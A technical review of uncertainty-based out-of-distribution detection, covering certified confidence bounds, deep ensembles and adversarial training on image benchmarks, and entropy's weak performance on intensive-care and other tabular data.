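A certified method instead computes an upper limit on the confidence throughout a box around the outlier. Interval arithmetic, a common way to do this, starts with the range of each input feature and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit computes three times the first minus twice the second. Its lowest possible value is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, and its highest is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1. The ranges of the logits in the last layer then give an upper limit on every class probability. Training can minimize this guaranteed limit on the stand-ins, instead of the highest confidence that ACET's search finds.

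The limit is valid but can be much too high, because interval arithmetic treats the units' ranges as independent. If two units both equal the first input, their difference is always zero, but their separate ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the final limit is useful only if the network is fairly constrained. GOOD (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trains a classifier to have certifiably low confidence around outliers. Meinke and colleagues say that the existing method for this task is hard to train and significantly limits accuracy.

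They report a classifier that combines certified detection with high accuracy on familiar inputs. One way to reconcile the two goals is to certify only a small separate detector and leave the main classifier unrestricted. Suppose the detector estimates a probability q that the input is familiar, and the system mixes the classifier's prediction with a uniform one:

$$\hat p_k(x) = q(x)\, p_k(x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

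Since no pₖ exceeds 1, the confidence of the mixture is at most q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes, if interval arithmetic shows that q stays below 0.05 throughout a box, the confidence there is at most 0.145, whatever the classifier predicts. This also guarantees high entropy, because entropy is the average of ln(1/p) over the mixture's class probabilities p, weighted by those probabilities, and so can't be lower than ln(1/p) for the most probable class. The entropy in the box is therefore at least ln(1/0.145), or 1.93 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30.

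Meinke and colleagues also prove that a small change to the architecture prevents their classifier from becoming overconfident far from the data. In a mixture like the one above, the prediction would approach the uniform one if q approached zero in every direction away from the data. But if the detector wrongly classifies an unfamiliar image as familiar, q is close to 1. The limit on confidence is then also close to 1, so it guarantees nothing about that image.

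## What did tests of ensembles and adversarial training find?

In most tests, ensembles separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better than single networks did, and most of the improvement came from the first five members. Adversarial training had smaller effects, which varied between datasets. A test on breast cancer data found a large improvement from using both methods together, but it can't show how much each contributed. Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble does anything that one larger network couldn't.

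### Digits and house numbers

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested both methods. For MNIST, they used networks with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each, with batch normalisation. They varied the number of networks in the ensemble and compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and ordinary training with extra copies of the inputs shifted in random directions. The random shifts were a control to check whether any extra examples near the data would help as much as adversarial ones. For comparison, they tested Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of one network with dropout left on.

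The first tests measured performance on held-out digits, using the error rate, the cross-entropy loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. All three measures improved as the ensemble grew. Adversarial training improved them further at every ensemble size, and by more than the random shifts did. The results were similar for a network with two hidden layers and for a convolutional one.

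Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a convolutional network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Adversarial training helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as they added networks to the ensemble. They suggest that adversarial training may hardly move the decision boundary when the classes are well separated, but say it isn't clear whether this applies to SVHN.

All of these measurements are on familiar images, so they don't test detection.

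### Letters, everyday objects and dogs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on unfamiliar inputs, letters from NotMNIST, and plotted histograms of the predictive entropy. The digits had low entropy with both ensembles and dropout. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of the letters much faster than adding dropout samples did. With dropout, the histogram for letters still had a peak near zero, so the network made confident predictions for some of them. With adversarial training, the main peak for letters moved to higher entropy slightly faster as the ensemble grew.

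The networks agreed most on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like the digit 1. Averaging their predictions can't help much with these letters, because every network has learned that a single vertical stroke is a 1.

The results were similar for networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. Dropout produced overconfident predictions, while the ensembles were more uncertain.

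In their third test, they trained networks on only the dog categories of ImageNet and used the other categories as unfamiliar data. This removes an easy clue, because the familiar and unfamiliar photographs come from the same collection, whereas digits and letters come from different ones. The entropy on the other categories again improved with ensemble size. They didn't try adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

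Ensembles trained on all thousand ImageNet classes performed better on familiar images than a single network did. The error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for an ensemble of five, and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. The cross-entropy loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789. On both measures, five networks achieved about 88% of the improvement that ten did.

The histograms suggest better detection, but the paper reports no AUROC to measure it. Higher entropy on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always mean better detection. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that temperature scaling gave CIFAR-10 networks the highest entropy of any method on images from SVHN. But temperature scaling can also raise the entropy of familiar images, and it usually changes the AUROC only a little.

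### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. They mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters and measured the accuracy of the answers it gave. Any answer to a letter counts as wrong, so confident predictions on letters lower the accuracy.

Suppose that out of 1,000 digits and 1,000 letters, 950 digits pass a threshold of 0.9, and the network classifies 945 of them correctly. If 400 letters also pass, the accuracy is 945 out of 1,350, or 70%. If only 50 letters pass, it is 94.5%.

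With dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds. The ensembles were much more accurate at those thresholds, so fewer letters must have passed them for each correctly classified digit.

This test is closer to how an engineer would use the network, but its results depend on the mix of inputs. If the example had 100 letters instead of 1,000, the weaker system would let through 40 letters and have an accuracy of 95%. The test also compares methods at the same confidence threshold, not at the same false-alarm rate. An ensemble is often less confident about digits too, so a threshold of 0.9 may reject more of them. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also plot how many inputs pass each threshold.

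In the same kind of test on DNA sequences from bacteria, the networks learned ten classes, and the test data also included sixty unfamiliar ones. Ensembles clearly did best, but even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct, compared with an overall accuracy of about 80% on the familiar classes alone.

### Breast cancer data against random rows

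Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles and adversarial training together in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They explain a classifier's decision by finding a small, realistic change to the input that would reverse it. Their method searches for altered inputs with low predictive entropy, so it depends on entropy being high for unrealistic inputs, which they checked in an appendix.

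They used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin Diagnostic dataset, in which each row contains measurements of a cell sample from a tumour and a label of benign or malignant. They scaled the features to lie between 0 and 1, and used 70% of the rows for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Each network had two hidden layers of 80 ReLU units, with batch normalisation. They used the fast gradient sign method for adversarial training, with a separate shift size for each feature. They used 50 networks in this experiment, compared with 20 in their others on this dataset.

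The unfamiliar inputs were rows of numbers sampled from a normal distribution. The entropies of the test rows and the random rows did not separate with one ordinarily trained network, but they separated clearly with 50 adversarially trained networks.

Schut and colleagues changed the number of networks and the training method at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. They show the result as two histograms and don't report an AUROC.

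The random rows may also have been very easy to recognise. The paper doesn't give the mean or standard deviation of the normal distribution. If these were 0 and 1, only 34% of the random values would fall between 0 and 1, the range of the training values. With just ten independent features, only about one row in 47,000 would have every value in that range. A simple range check could then catch nearly all the random rows without a neural network.

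The test would be harder if each random column instead had the same mean and spread as the real one. Most values would look normal, and only their combinations would be strange, such as a cell nucleus with a large radius and a small area. The rows would still be synthetic, though, and a hospital is more likely to receive measurements from a different kind of patient or a different instrument. The next section covers tests on such data.

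### A comparison that would separate the two effects

To find out what each method contributes, one would compare four classifiers on the same data: one ordinary network, one adversarially trained network, an ensemble of ordinary networks, and an ensemble of adversarially trained ones. Write A(1) and A(50) for the AUROCs of one and fifty ordinary networks, and A′(1) and A′(50) for those of adversarially trained ones. The benefit of averaging without adversarial training is A(50) − A(1), and the benefit of adversarial training without averaging is A′(1) − A(1). The two methods may also affect each other, which one can measure as

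$$\big[A'(50) - A(50)\big] - \big[A'(1) - A(1)\big]$$

A negative value means adversarial training helps an ensemble less than it helps a single network. The SVHN results on familiar images had this pattern. One would also need to repeat the training several times, because a single network's AUROC can vary a lot between runs.

Several experiments cover parts of this comparison:

| Data | One ordinary network | One adversarially trained | Ordinary ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | Measure |
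|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against letters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entropy histograms |
| Regression tables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Described without numbers | Loss on familiar rows |
| Breast cancer against random rows | Yes | No | No | Yes | Entropy histograms |
| Images against other images or noise | No | No | Yes | Yes | AUROC at low false-alarm rates |

The experiment on digits and letters includes all four combinations, and ensemble size had the larger effect there. The last row refers to Everett and colleagues' experiments, in which adversarial training with the original labels had mixed effects.

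The regression results come from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who used tabular data to predict quantities such as house prices and concrete strength. Each network predicted a mean and a variance, and the loss was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions and can be negative.

| Dataset | One ordinary network | One adversarially trained | Five ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
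| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |

Averaging five networks lowered the average loss on the first three datasets, but by little compared with the variation between train-test splits. Adversarial training made little difference on those three and made results worse on the fourth. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that adding it to the ensemble gave very similar results to the ensemble alone. These findings make it more likely that averaging also accounted for most of the effect on the breast cancer data, but the evidence is indirect because these are regression tasks whose test rows resemble the training data.

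Schut and colleagues varied ensemble size and adversarial training separately on MNIST, but they measured the quality of their explanations instead of the entropy. Adding networks to the ensemble made the explanations more realistic, up to about ten networks. Adversarial training also made them more realistic, but with larger changes to the image.

### AUROC by ensemble size

In *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, Valdenegro-Toro (2019) measured how ensemble size affects detection. He trained convolutional networks on SVHN without adversarial training and used CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. He scored each input by the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

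| Networks | AUROC | Mean entropy, SVHN (nats) | Mean entropy, CIFAR-10 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.054 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.112 | 1.325 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.125 | 1.589 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.130 | 1.665 |

Going from one network to five doubled the mean entropy on familiar images and multiplied it by almost five on unfamiliar ones. Detection requires this larger increase on unfamiliar images. Adding ten more networks improved the AUROC by only 0.01.

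However, the single network was a weak baseline. Hein and colleagues' ordinary SVHN network had an AUROC of 0.938 against CIFAR-10, using confidence as the score. Valdenegro-Toro reports another single network with an AUROC of only 0.655. The size of the ensemble's improvement therefore depends heavily on the single network used for comparison.

That other network was the starting point for sub-ensembles, which reduce computation by sharing early layers. Building one involves training a complete network, freezing its early layers, and retraining the later layers several times from new random weights. The AUROC rose to 0.957 with five sets of later layers and 0.973 with fifteen. Depending on how many layers they share, sub-ensembles can need up to 15 times less computation than full ensembles of this network.

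Sharing layers between ensemble members worked badly for Schweighofer and colleagues on ImageNet, but they retrained only the last layer. Valdenegro-Toro's sub-ensembles also retrain at least one hidden layer, so their members can differ more.

Other tests found smaller improvements. Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, compared one network with an ensemble of five on credit card transactions. They trained the networks on transactions in which the main anonymised feature was below −3, and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.63 for one network and about 0.70 for five. They also tested photographs of landscapes and buildings, and made the unfamiliar images by inverting the green channel. On these, the AUROC rose from 0.63 for one network to 0.76 for five.

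Each input's score was the average of the five networks' own entropies, not the entropy of their average prediction. This score leaves out the networks' disagreement, so disagreement can't explain the improvement. One network's entropy is a noisy measure of how unfamiliar an input is, and averaging five probably removes some of the noise.

### When the data change gradually

Many changes in real data are gradual, such as a camera lens getting dirty or a business's customers changing. Ovadia and colleagues studied such changes by distorting test inputs whose labels they knew. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. For a table of online adverts, where the network predicts whether a user clicks, they replaced a share of the categorical values with random ones.

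They measured the expected calibration error. This is the average absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. An error of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The table gives the median and, after the slash, the upper quartile over all distorted versions of each dataset. The ensembles had ten members.

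| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Online adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

The ensembles' advantage on images was largest under strong distortion. Temperature scaling worked well for small changes but much less well for large ones, because a constant chosen on familiar data may not suit other data.

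On the adverts, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network. It still had a lower median Brier score (0.366 compared with 0.385), which also rewards separating likely clicks from unlikely ones. When more than 60% of the categorical values were random, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble. The adverts are the only tabular dataset in the comparison, and ensembles don't have the clear advantage on them that they have on images.

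The results on MNIST also differed from those on other datasets. Most methods gave NotMNIST letters very low entropy, and a form of approximate Bayesian inference did best under strong shifts even though it did worst on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST doesn't carry over to other datasets, which is a reason not to rely too much on Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results with digits and letters.

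The researchers also trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on posts about ten others. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics.

### Could one larger network do as well?

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble's advantage comes simply from having more weights than a single network. They doubled the number of filters in their single networks for CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong distortion, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones.

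Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble, and that disagreement between the ensemble's members carries no extra information about whether the data have changed.

To test the second claim, they split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They mainly used a quadratic measure instead of entropy, and report similar results with the entropy-based split into mutual information and average entropy:

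$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(1 - \sum_k \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2\Big) \;+\; \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m\big(p_k^{(m)}\big)$$

The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the members, and the second is the variance of their probabilities, which measures disagreement. In the earlier example, three networks give class A a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The total uncertainty is 0.48, of which 0.02 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.46 is disagreement.

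Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between ensemble members, measured by variance, helps distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones on which the members are equally uncertain. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs, but they were also more uncertain individually. Among inputs with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

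By contrast, a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference, had higher variance outside its training data after the same correction. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating the members of a deep ensemble as samples from a true Bayesian posterior, and against relying on their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of four networks and one wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. On the original test set, the ensemble's improvement over one small network on each image had a correlation of 0.81 with the wider network's improvement. On the newer set, the correlation was 0.76. So the ensemble and the wider network mostly improved predictions on the same images.

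Finally, they compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar data largely predicts its accuracy on changed data, and the ensembles followed the same trend. In loss, Brier score and calibration error, the ensembles also did no better on changed data than single networks with similar results on familiar data. Combining different architectures in one ensemble didn't change this.

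The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because adding weights to a network doesn't guarantee that it will match an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks were no more accurate under strong distortion, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance.

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the main limitation of Abe and colleagues' study is that all their test images, both new photographs and distorted ones, belong to classes the networks learned. None was like a letter shown to a digit classifier. Far from the training data, ensemble members can disagree strongly even when each is certain. Abe and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it in their data. Schweighofer and colleagues' ensembles detected unfamiliar characters and clothing better than a single network did, but the study did not compare them with a larger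 network matched for accuracy. A direct test would match the ensemble and the larger network for accuracy on familiar data, then compare the AUROCs of their entropies for detecting new classes.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also doubt that disagreement explains the success of ensembles. In ImageNet-scale detection tests, the ensemble's mutual information gave an FPR95 30–40% worse than a single network's entropy on some datasets. They suggest that ensembles help because detection is itself a task of classifying inputs as "familiar" or "unfamiliar", and averaging several different detectors improves accuracy. Martin and Elster's results fit this explanation, since their score improved without measuring disagreement.

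Ensembles remain useful in practice even if Abe and colleagues are right. They call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They suggest the choice between a single network and an ensemble may depend mostly on how much computation is available for training and for each prediction.

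## Does the separation hold on real tabular data?

The separation usually does not hold on real tabular data. On intensive-care records, most patient groups left out of training had about the same entropies as familiar patients, with newborns the main exception. Corrupting a measurement often lowered the entropy. Ensembles of ordinary networks did little better than single networks. The clear gap between real and random rows in the breast cancer experiment is therefore a poor guide to how entropy behaves on realistic unfamiliar rows.

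### How tables differ from images

Unlike pixel values, many columns in a table have no fixed upper limit, so a nurse can type a heart rate of 800 instead of 80. Engineers usually standardise each column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If heart rates have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, the mistyped value becomes 47.7, far outside the training data. The theory that networks become certain far from the data therefore applies more directly to tables than to images.

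Missing values cause the opposite problem. Engineers often replace them with the column's mean, which becomes 0 after standardisation. A patient with no recorded temperature then appears to have an average one.

Many tabular tasks have only two classes, such as death or survival. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank inputs identically, so a single network's results for confidence also hold for entropy. Unfamiliar rows also seldom belong to new classes. Ulmer and colleagues consider a new class very unlikely in a clinical task with two outcomes, so they test on new kinds of patients instead of rows from an unrelated dataset.

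The two classes are often very unequal. In these studies, between 7% and 13% of patients die in hospital, depending on the dataset, and a predicted risk of 0.13 has an entropy of 0.39 nats. Entropy rises with predicted risk up to 0.5, so if most predictions are below 0.5, unusually high entropy mainly indicates a high predicted risk of death.

### Three studies of intensive-care patients

Ulmer and colleagues used 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a dataset from one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many hospitals across the United States. They divided the record of each of 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, into seven overlapping stretches (the whole record, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%). For each stretch they computed six statistics, including the minimum, the mean and the number of measurements, which gives 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features.

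They compared logistic regression, a single ReLU network with and without temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop, and ordinary, bagged and anchored ensembles. Bayes by Backprop learns a distribution for every weight and samples networks from these distributions. They used confidence and entropy as scores for single networks, and entropy, mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted risk for methods that average several predictions.

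For comparison, they trained two models that ignore the labels and learn only what familiar rows look like. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row and then reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar row. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis, which fits a simple probability distribution to the rows. Below, "density models" refers to both, although an autoencoder doesn't strictly estimate a density.

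Most of the classifiers predicted death about equally well on MIMIC-III. The AUROC for this task was 0.847 for both the single network and the ordinary ensemble and 0.837 for the anchored ensemble, but only 0.628 for Bayes by Backprop.

Two other studies used the same prediction task. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, used the same MIMIC-III stays with 714 features and compared an ensemble of five networks with a variational autoencoder. Because deaths were rare, they gave them more weight in the training loss. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. They compared seven density models with 17 scores computed from three types of trained classifier: a plain network, a residual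 network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables.

The ensembles in these studies all consist of networks trained in the ordinary way, so the combination of ensembles and adversarial training from the breast cancer experiment seems not to have been tested on hospital data.

### One corrupted value

To imitate faulty sensors and typing errors, Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test row. They repeated this for 100 features and measured how well each score separated the corrupted rows from the originals. For most classifiers, including the ordinary ensemble, the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the factor grew, regardless of the score, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, Bayes by Backprop and the two density models.

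Meijerink and colleagues found the same in their MIMIC-III ensemble and in another trained on 6,000 bank customers to predict who would leave. The ensembles became more certain, on average, after the corruption.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give exact figures. The table shows the AUROC for eICU.

| Score | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, plain network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
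| Confidence, residual network | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Confidence, FT-Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |

With a factor of 1,000, the plain network gave a corrupted row higher entropy than an original row in only 14% of pairs. Flagging low entropy instead would also flag every familiar patient with a clear prognosis. Temperature scaling changed almost nothing, as expected with two classes.

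Even the autoencoder levels off at 0.900, perhaps because some "corrupted" rows are identical to the originals. The test multiplies values by 1,000, which leaves zeros unchanged. If a fifth of the rows stayed the same, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.90.

The FT-Transformer avoided the worst failures, but at a factor of 10 its detection was still close to chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which relates the columns of a row to one another, but they didn't test this explanation. Layer normalisation, which limits how large the logits can grow, is another possible reason. In their two-dimensional example, the FT-Transformer's confidence still rose with distance in some directions.

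Meijerink and colleagues point out that a confident prediction from an impossible value can be reasonable. If a network has learned that a higher temperature means a higher risk, it will predict a very high risk for a patient at 100 °C. They suggest catching such values before they reach the network. A range check could do this, but it would miss a wrong value within the normal range.

### Patient groups and other hospitals

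For their second test, Ulmer and colleagues removed one group of patients from the training data and tried to detect it. The groups were men, women, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, emergency admissions, and patients with diagnoses such as epilepsy or thyroid disorders. In MIMIC-III they also used newborns, whom their age limit had already excluded.

Newborns were the only group that the models could reliably detect. Detecting them is useful because six of the eight classifiers predicted newborn deaths worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.38. For the other groups, neither the classifiers nor the density models separated familiar from unfamiliar patients, though the density models failed less badly.

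Ulmer and colleagues note that newborns had the highest share of significantly different features among the MIMIC-III groups, at 69.9%. But the share was 64.5% for elective admissions in the same dataset and 81.3% for elective admissions in eICU, which went undetected. Statistical significance is a weak guide here because the groups are so large. With about 6,500 elective stays and 31,600 others in eICU, a difference of 0.035 standard deviations between the group means is significant at the 1% level. If a normally distributed feature differs by that much, its AUROC for telling the groups apart is 0.51.

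In the third test, Ulmer and colleagues treated all of eICU as unfamiliar data for models trained on MIMIC-III, then swapped the two datasets. A two-dimensional plot of the records showed almost no overlap between the datasets, and the density models did best in both directions. The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop also did well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU. They therefore attribute these successes to peculiarities of the training data and the particular model weights.

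Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran similar tests, with these AUROCs:

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Confidence, plain network | Confidence, FT-Transformer | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, 70 or younger | 0.463 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnicities | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, 70 or younger | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.568 |
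| MIMIC-IV, cardiac unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.794 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.512 | 0.743 | 0.965 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.134 | 0.661 | 0.998 |

None of the three scores in the table did much better than guessing on the age and ethnicity groups. Patients from other intensive-care units were easier to detect, probably because heart surgery patients receive quite different care. The last two rows are the strongest evidence against entropy, because the autoencoder separated the two datasets almost perfectly while the plain network's score was close to guessing in one direction and far below it in the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that networks trained on eICU were less overconfident because its data come from many hospitals, but they didn't test this.

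### Worse predictions without a warning

Missing a group does little harm if the predictions for it are still good. In Ulmer and colleagues' third test, the ordinary networks and ensembles mostly failed to detect the change of hospital, but they still predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions, so the change didn't harm their ranking of patients.

Emergency admissions were different. When Ulmer and colleagues left them out of the MIMIC-III training data, the AUROC for predicting death in this group fell to 0.71–0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. The uncertainty scores detected these patients barely better than chance. The researchers warn that a hospital might treat several such patients before anyone noticed that the predictions had worsened.

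The drop in accuracy may be partly due to a lack of data. Meijerink and colleagues report that this cohort has 18,299 emergency stays and only 2,840 elective ones, 3.4% of which ended in death. Without the emergency admissions, the networks had fewer than 100 deaths to learn from.

Meijerink and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern on the same patients. Their ensemble detected emergency admissions better than any other group. It also tended to be more uncertain about groups it predicted worse, which they consider the most important property of an uncertainty score. The two studies differ in the number of features, the size of the networks and the use of class weights, and no experiment has shown which of these differences matters. An engineer therefore can't assume that poor predictions will come with high entropy.

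In Meijerink and colleagues' study, predictions for elective admissions had lower entropy than those for familiar patients, possibly because elective patients have low risk. Without class weights, a prediction equal to the elective patients' average risk of 3.4% has an entropy of 0.15 nats, while one equal to the emergency patients' average of 14.8% has 0.42 nats. A network that correctly recognises elective patients as low-risk will therefore give them low entropy, even if it saw none in training. Neither study tested this explanation.

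### Tree ensembles and pretrained models

Many engineers use ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and its prediction depends only on the results. If the highest threshold for heart rate in any tree is 180, changing it from 181 to 18,000 doesn't change the prediction. The entropy therefore neither falls towards zero nor rises as the value grows, so an extreme value may not trigger an alarm.

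There is little published evidence on how well the entropy of tree ensembles detects unfamiliar rows. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, include tree ensembles in a comparison but mainly study pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN. These models take the labelled training rows, called the context, together with each new row and predict the new row's class in one pass, without adjusting their weights for the task. TabPFN learned to do this from synthetic datasets, so its uncertainty depends heavily on how its developers generated them, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

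Wu and colleagues collected 14 tables whose rows belong to people, courses or other entities. They removed one class from the context and took all the test rows from new entities. A good detector should flag rows from the missing class and accept rows from new entities whose class is in the context. TabPFN's confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.566, compared with 0.742 for the distance to the nearest context rows. Entropy was no better than confidence, with a mean of about 0.56 in a larger set of trials. On four of the tables, the AUROC for confidence was between 0.13 and 0.24.

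In a table of gesture recordings, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people making known gestures, 0.51 for new people making known gestures, and 0.76 for the missing class. An entropy threshold would therefore flag many of the new people's known gestures and accept much of the missing class.

To explain why new entities look unfamiliar, Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which nearby context rows vote for their own class:

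$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\alpha \pi_y + \sum_{i} \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]}{\alpha + \sum_{i} \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)}$$

Here π_y is the prior probability of class y, α is the weight of the prior, and β is a function that shrinks to zero with distance. The indicator is 1 if context row i belongs to class y and 0 otherwise. Far from all the context rows, the votes vanish and the prediction returns to the prior, so entropy rises with distance, whereas in a ReLU network it falls. But entropy then can't distinguish a new person from a new class if they are equally far from the context. The model also doesn't fit every table, since on three of them rows further from the context got higher confidence.

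When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar entities with new ones among the known-class test rows, the AUROC for confidence fell by 5.1 percentage points for CatBoost, a popular tree ensemble. It fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three pretrained models, and by 2.1 points for TabM, a neural network trained on each table. These drops don't show how good detection was before or after the replacement.

Pretrained models do need some kind of warning when the data shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on shifts in region, household poverty and the share of each label. They report that the AUROC for predicting the label fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift.

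*When to Trust a PFN* proposes an alarm meant to respond only to shifts that harm predictions. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a batch of new rows while still classifying labelled familiar rows correctly. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these two goals conflict and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. An unusually low loss therefore triggers the alarm.

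On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, and it gave relatively few false alarms on harmless ones. However, the researchers chose its learning rates using examples of shifted data, which an engineer wouldn't normally have. Their proof that the loss falls under a large enough shift also relies on a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

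### Why random rows are easier to detect than new kinds of patients

Overlap with the training population explains some of the failures, because a 60-year-old's record can look like a 75-year-old's. The density models, which don't depend on the classifier, also did little better than guessing on most age and ethnicity groups, which is some evidence for this explanation. But overlap can't explain the failure to distinguish eICU from MIMIC-IV, because the autoencoder separated them almost perfectly.

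In that case, the information is lost between the network's features and its output. For the residual network trained on MIMIC-IV, confidence had an AUROC of 0.195 against eICU, while a distance computed from the same network's features had one of 0.997. The features of the eICU patients were unusual, but the last layer still turned them into confident predictions. The scaling tests directly support this explanation, since entropy fell as a row was moved further from the data. Meijerink and colleagues also tried more flexible models and smaller training sets, but neither removed the confident regions far from the data.

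Random rows may get high entropy because they break the correlations between columns. Suppose a linear classifier has ten features, each of which adds or subtracts 1 from the logit gap. In real patients, the contributions might all have the same sign, giving a gap of 10 and an entropy of 0.0005 nats. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the gap is typically about 3.2, with an entropy of 0.17 nats. A new kind of patient usually still shows these correlations, because the same illness affects many measurements at once.

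None of the hospital studies tested this explanation, but *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports a result that fits it. On the Colon dataset, this pretrained model's mean entropy was 0.106 nats for real rows, 0.424 for Gaussian noise and 0.446 after a column-wise permutation. If the permutation shuffled the values within each column, it kept every column's distribution, so the higher entropy would have to come from the changed combinations of values across columns. However, this is only one dataset, and mean entropies don't show how much the entropy distributions overlap.

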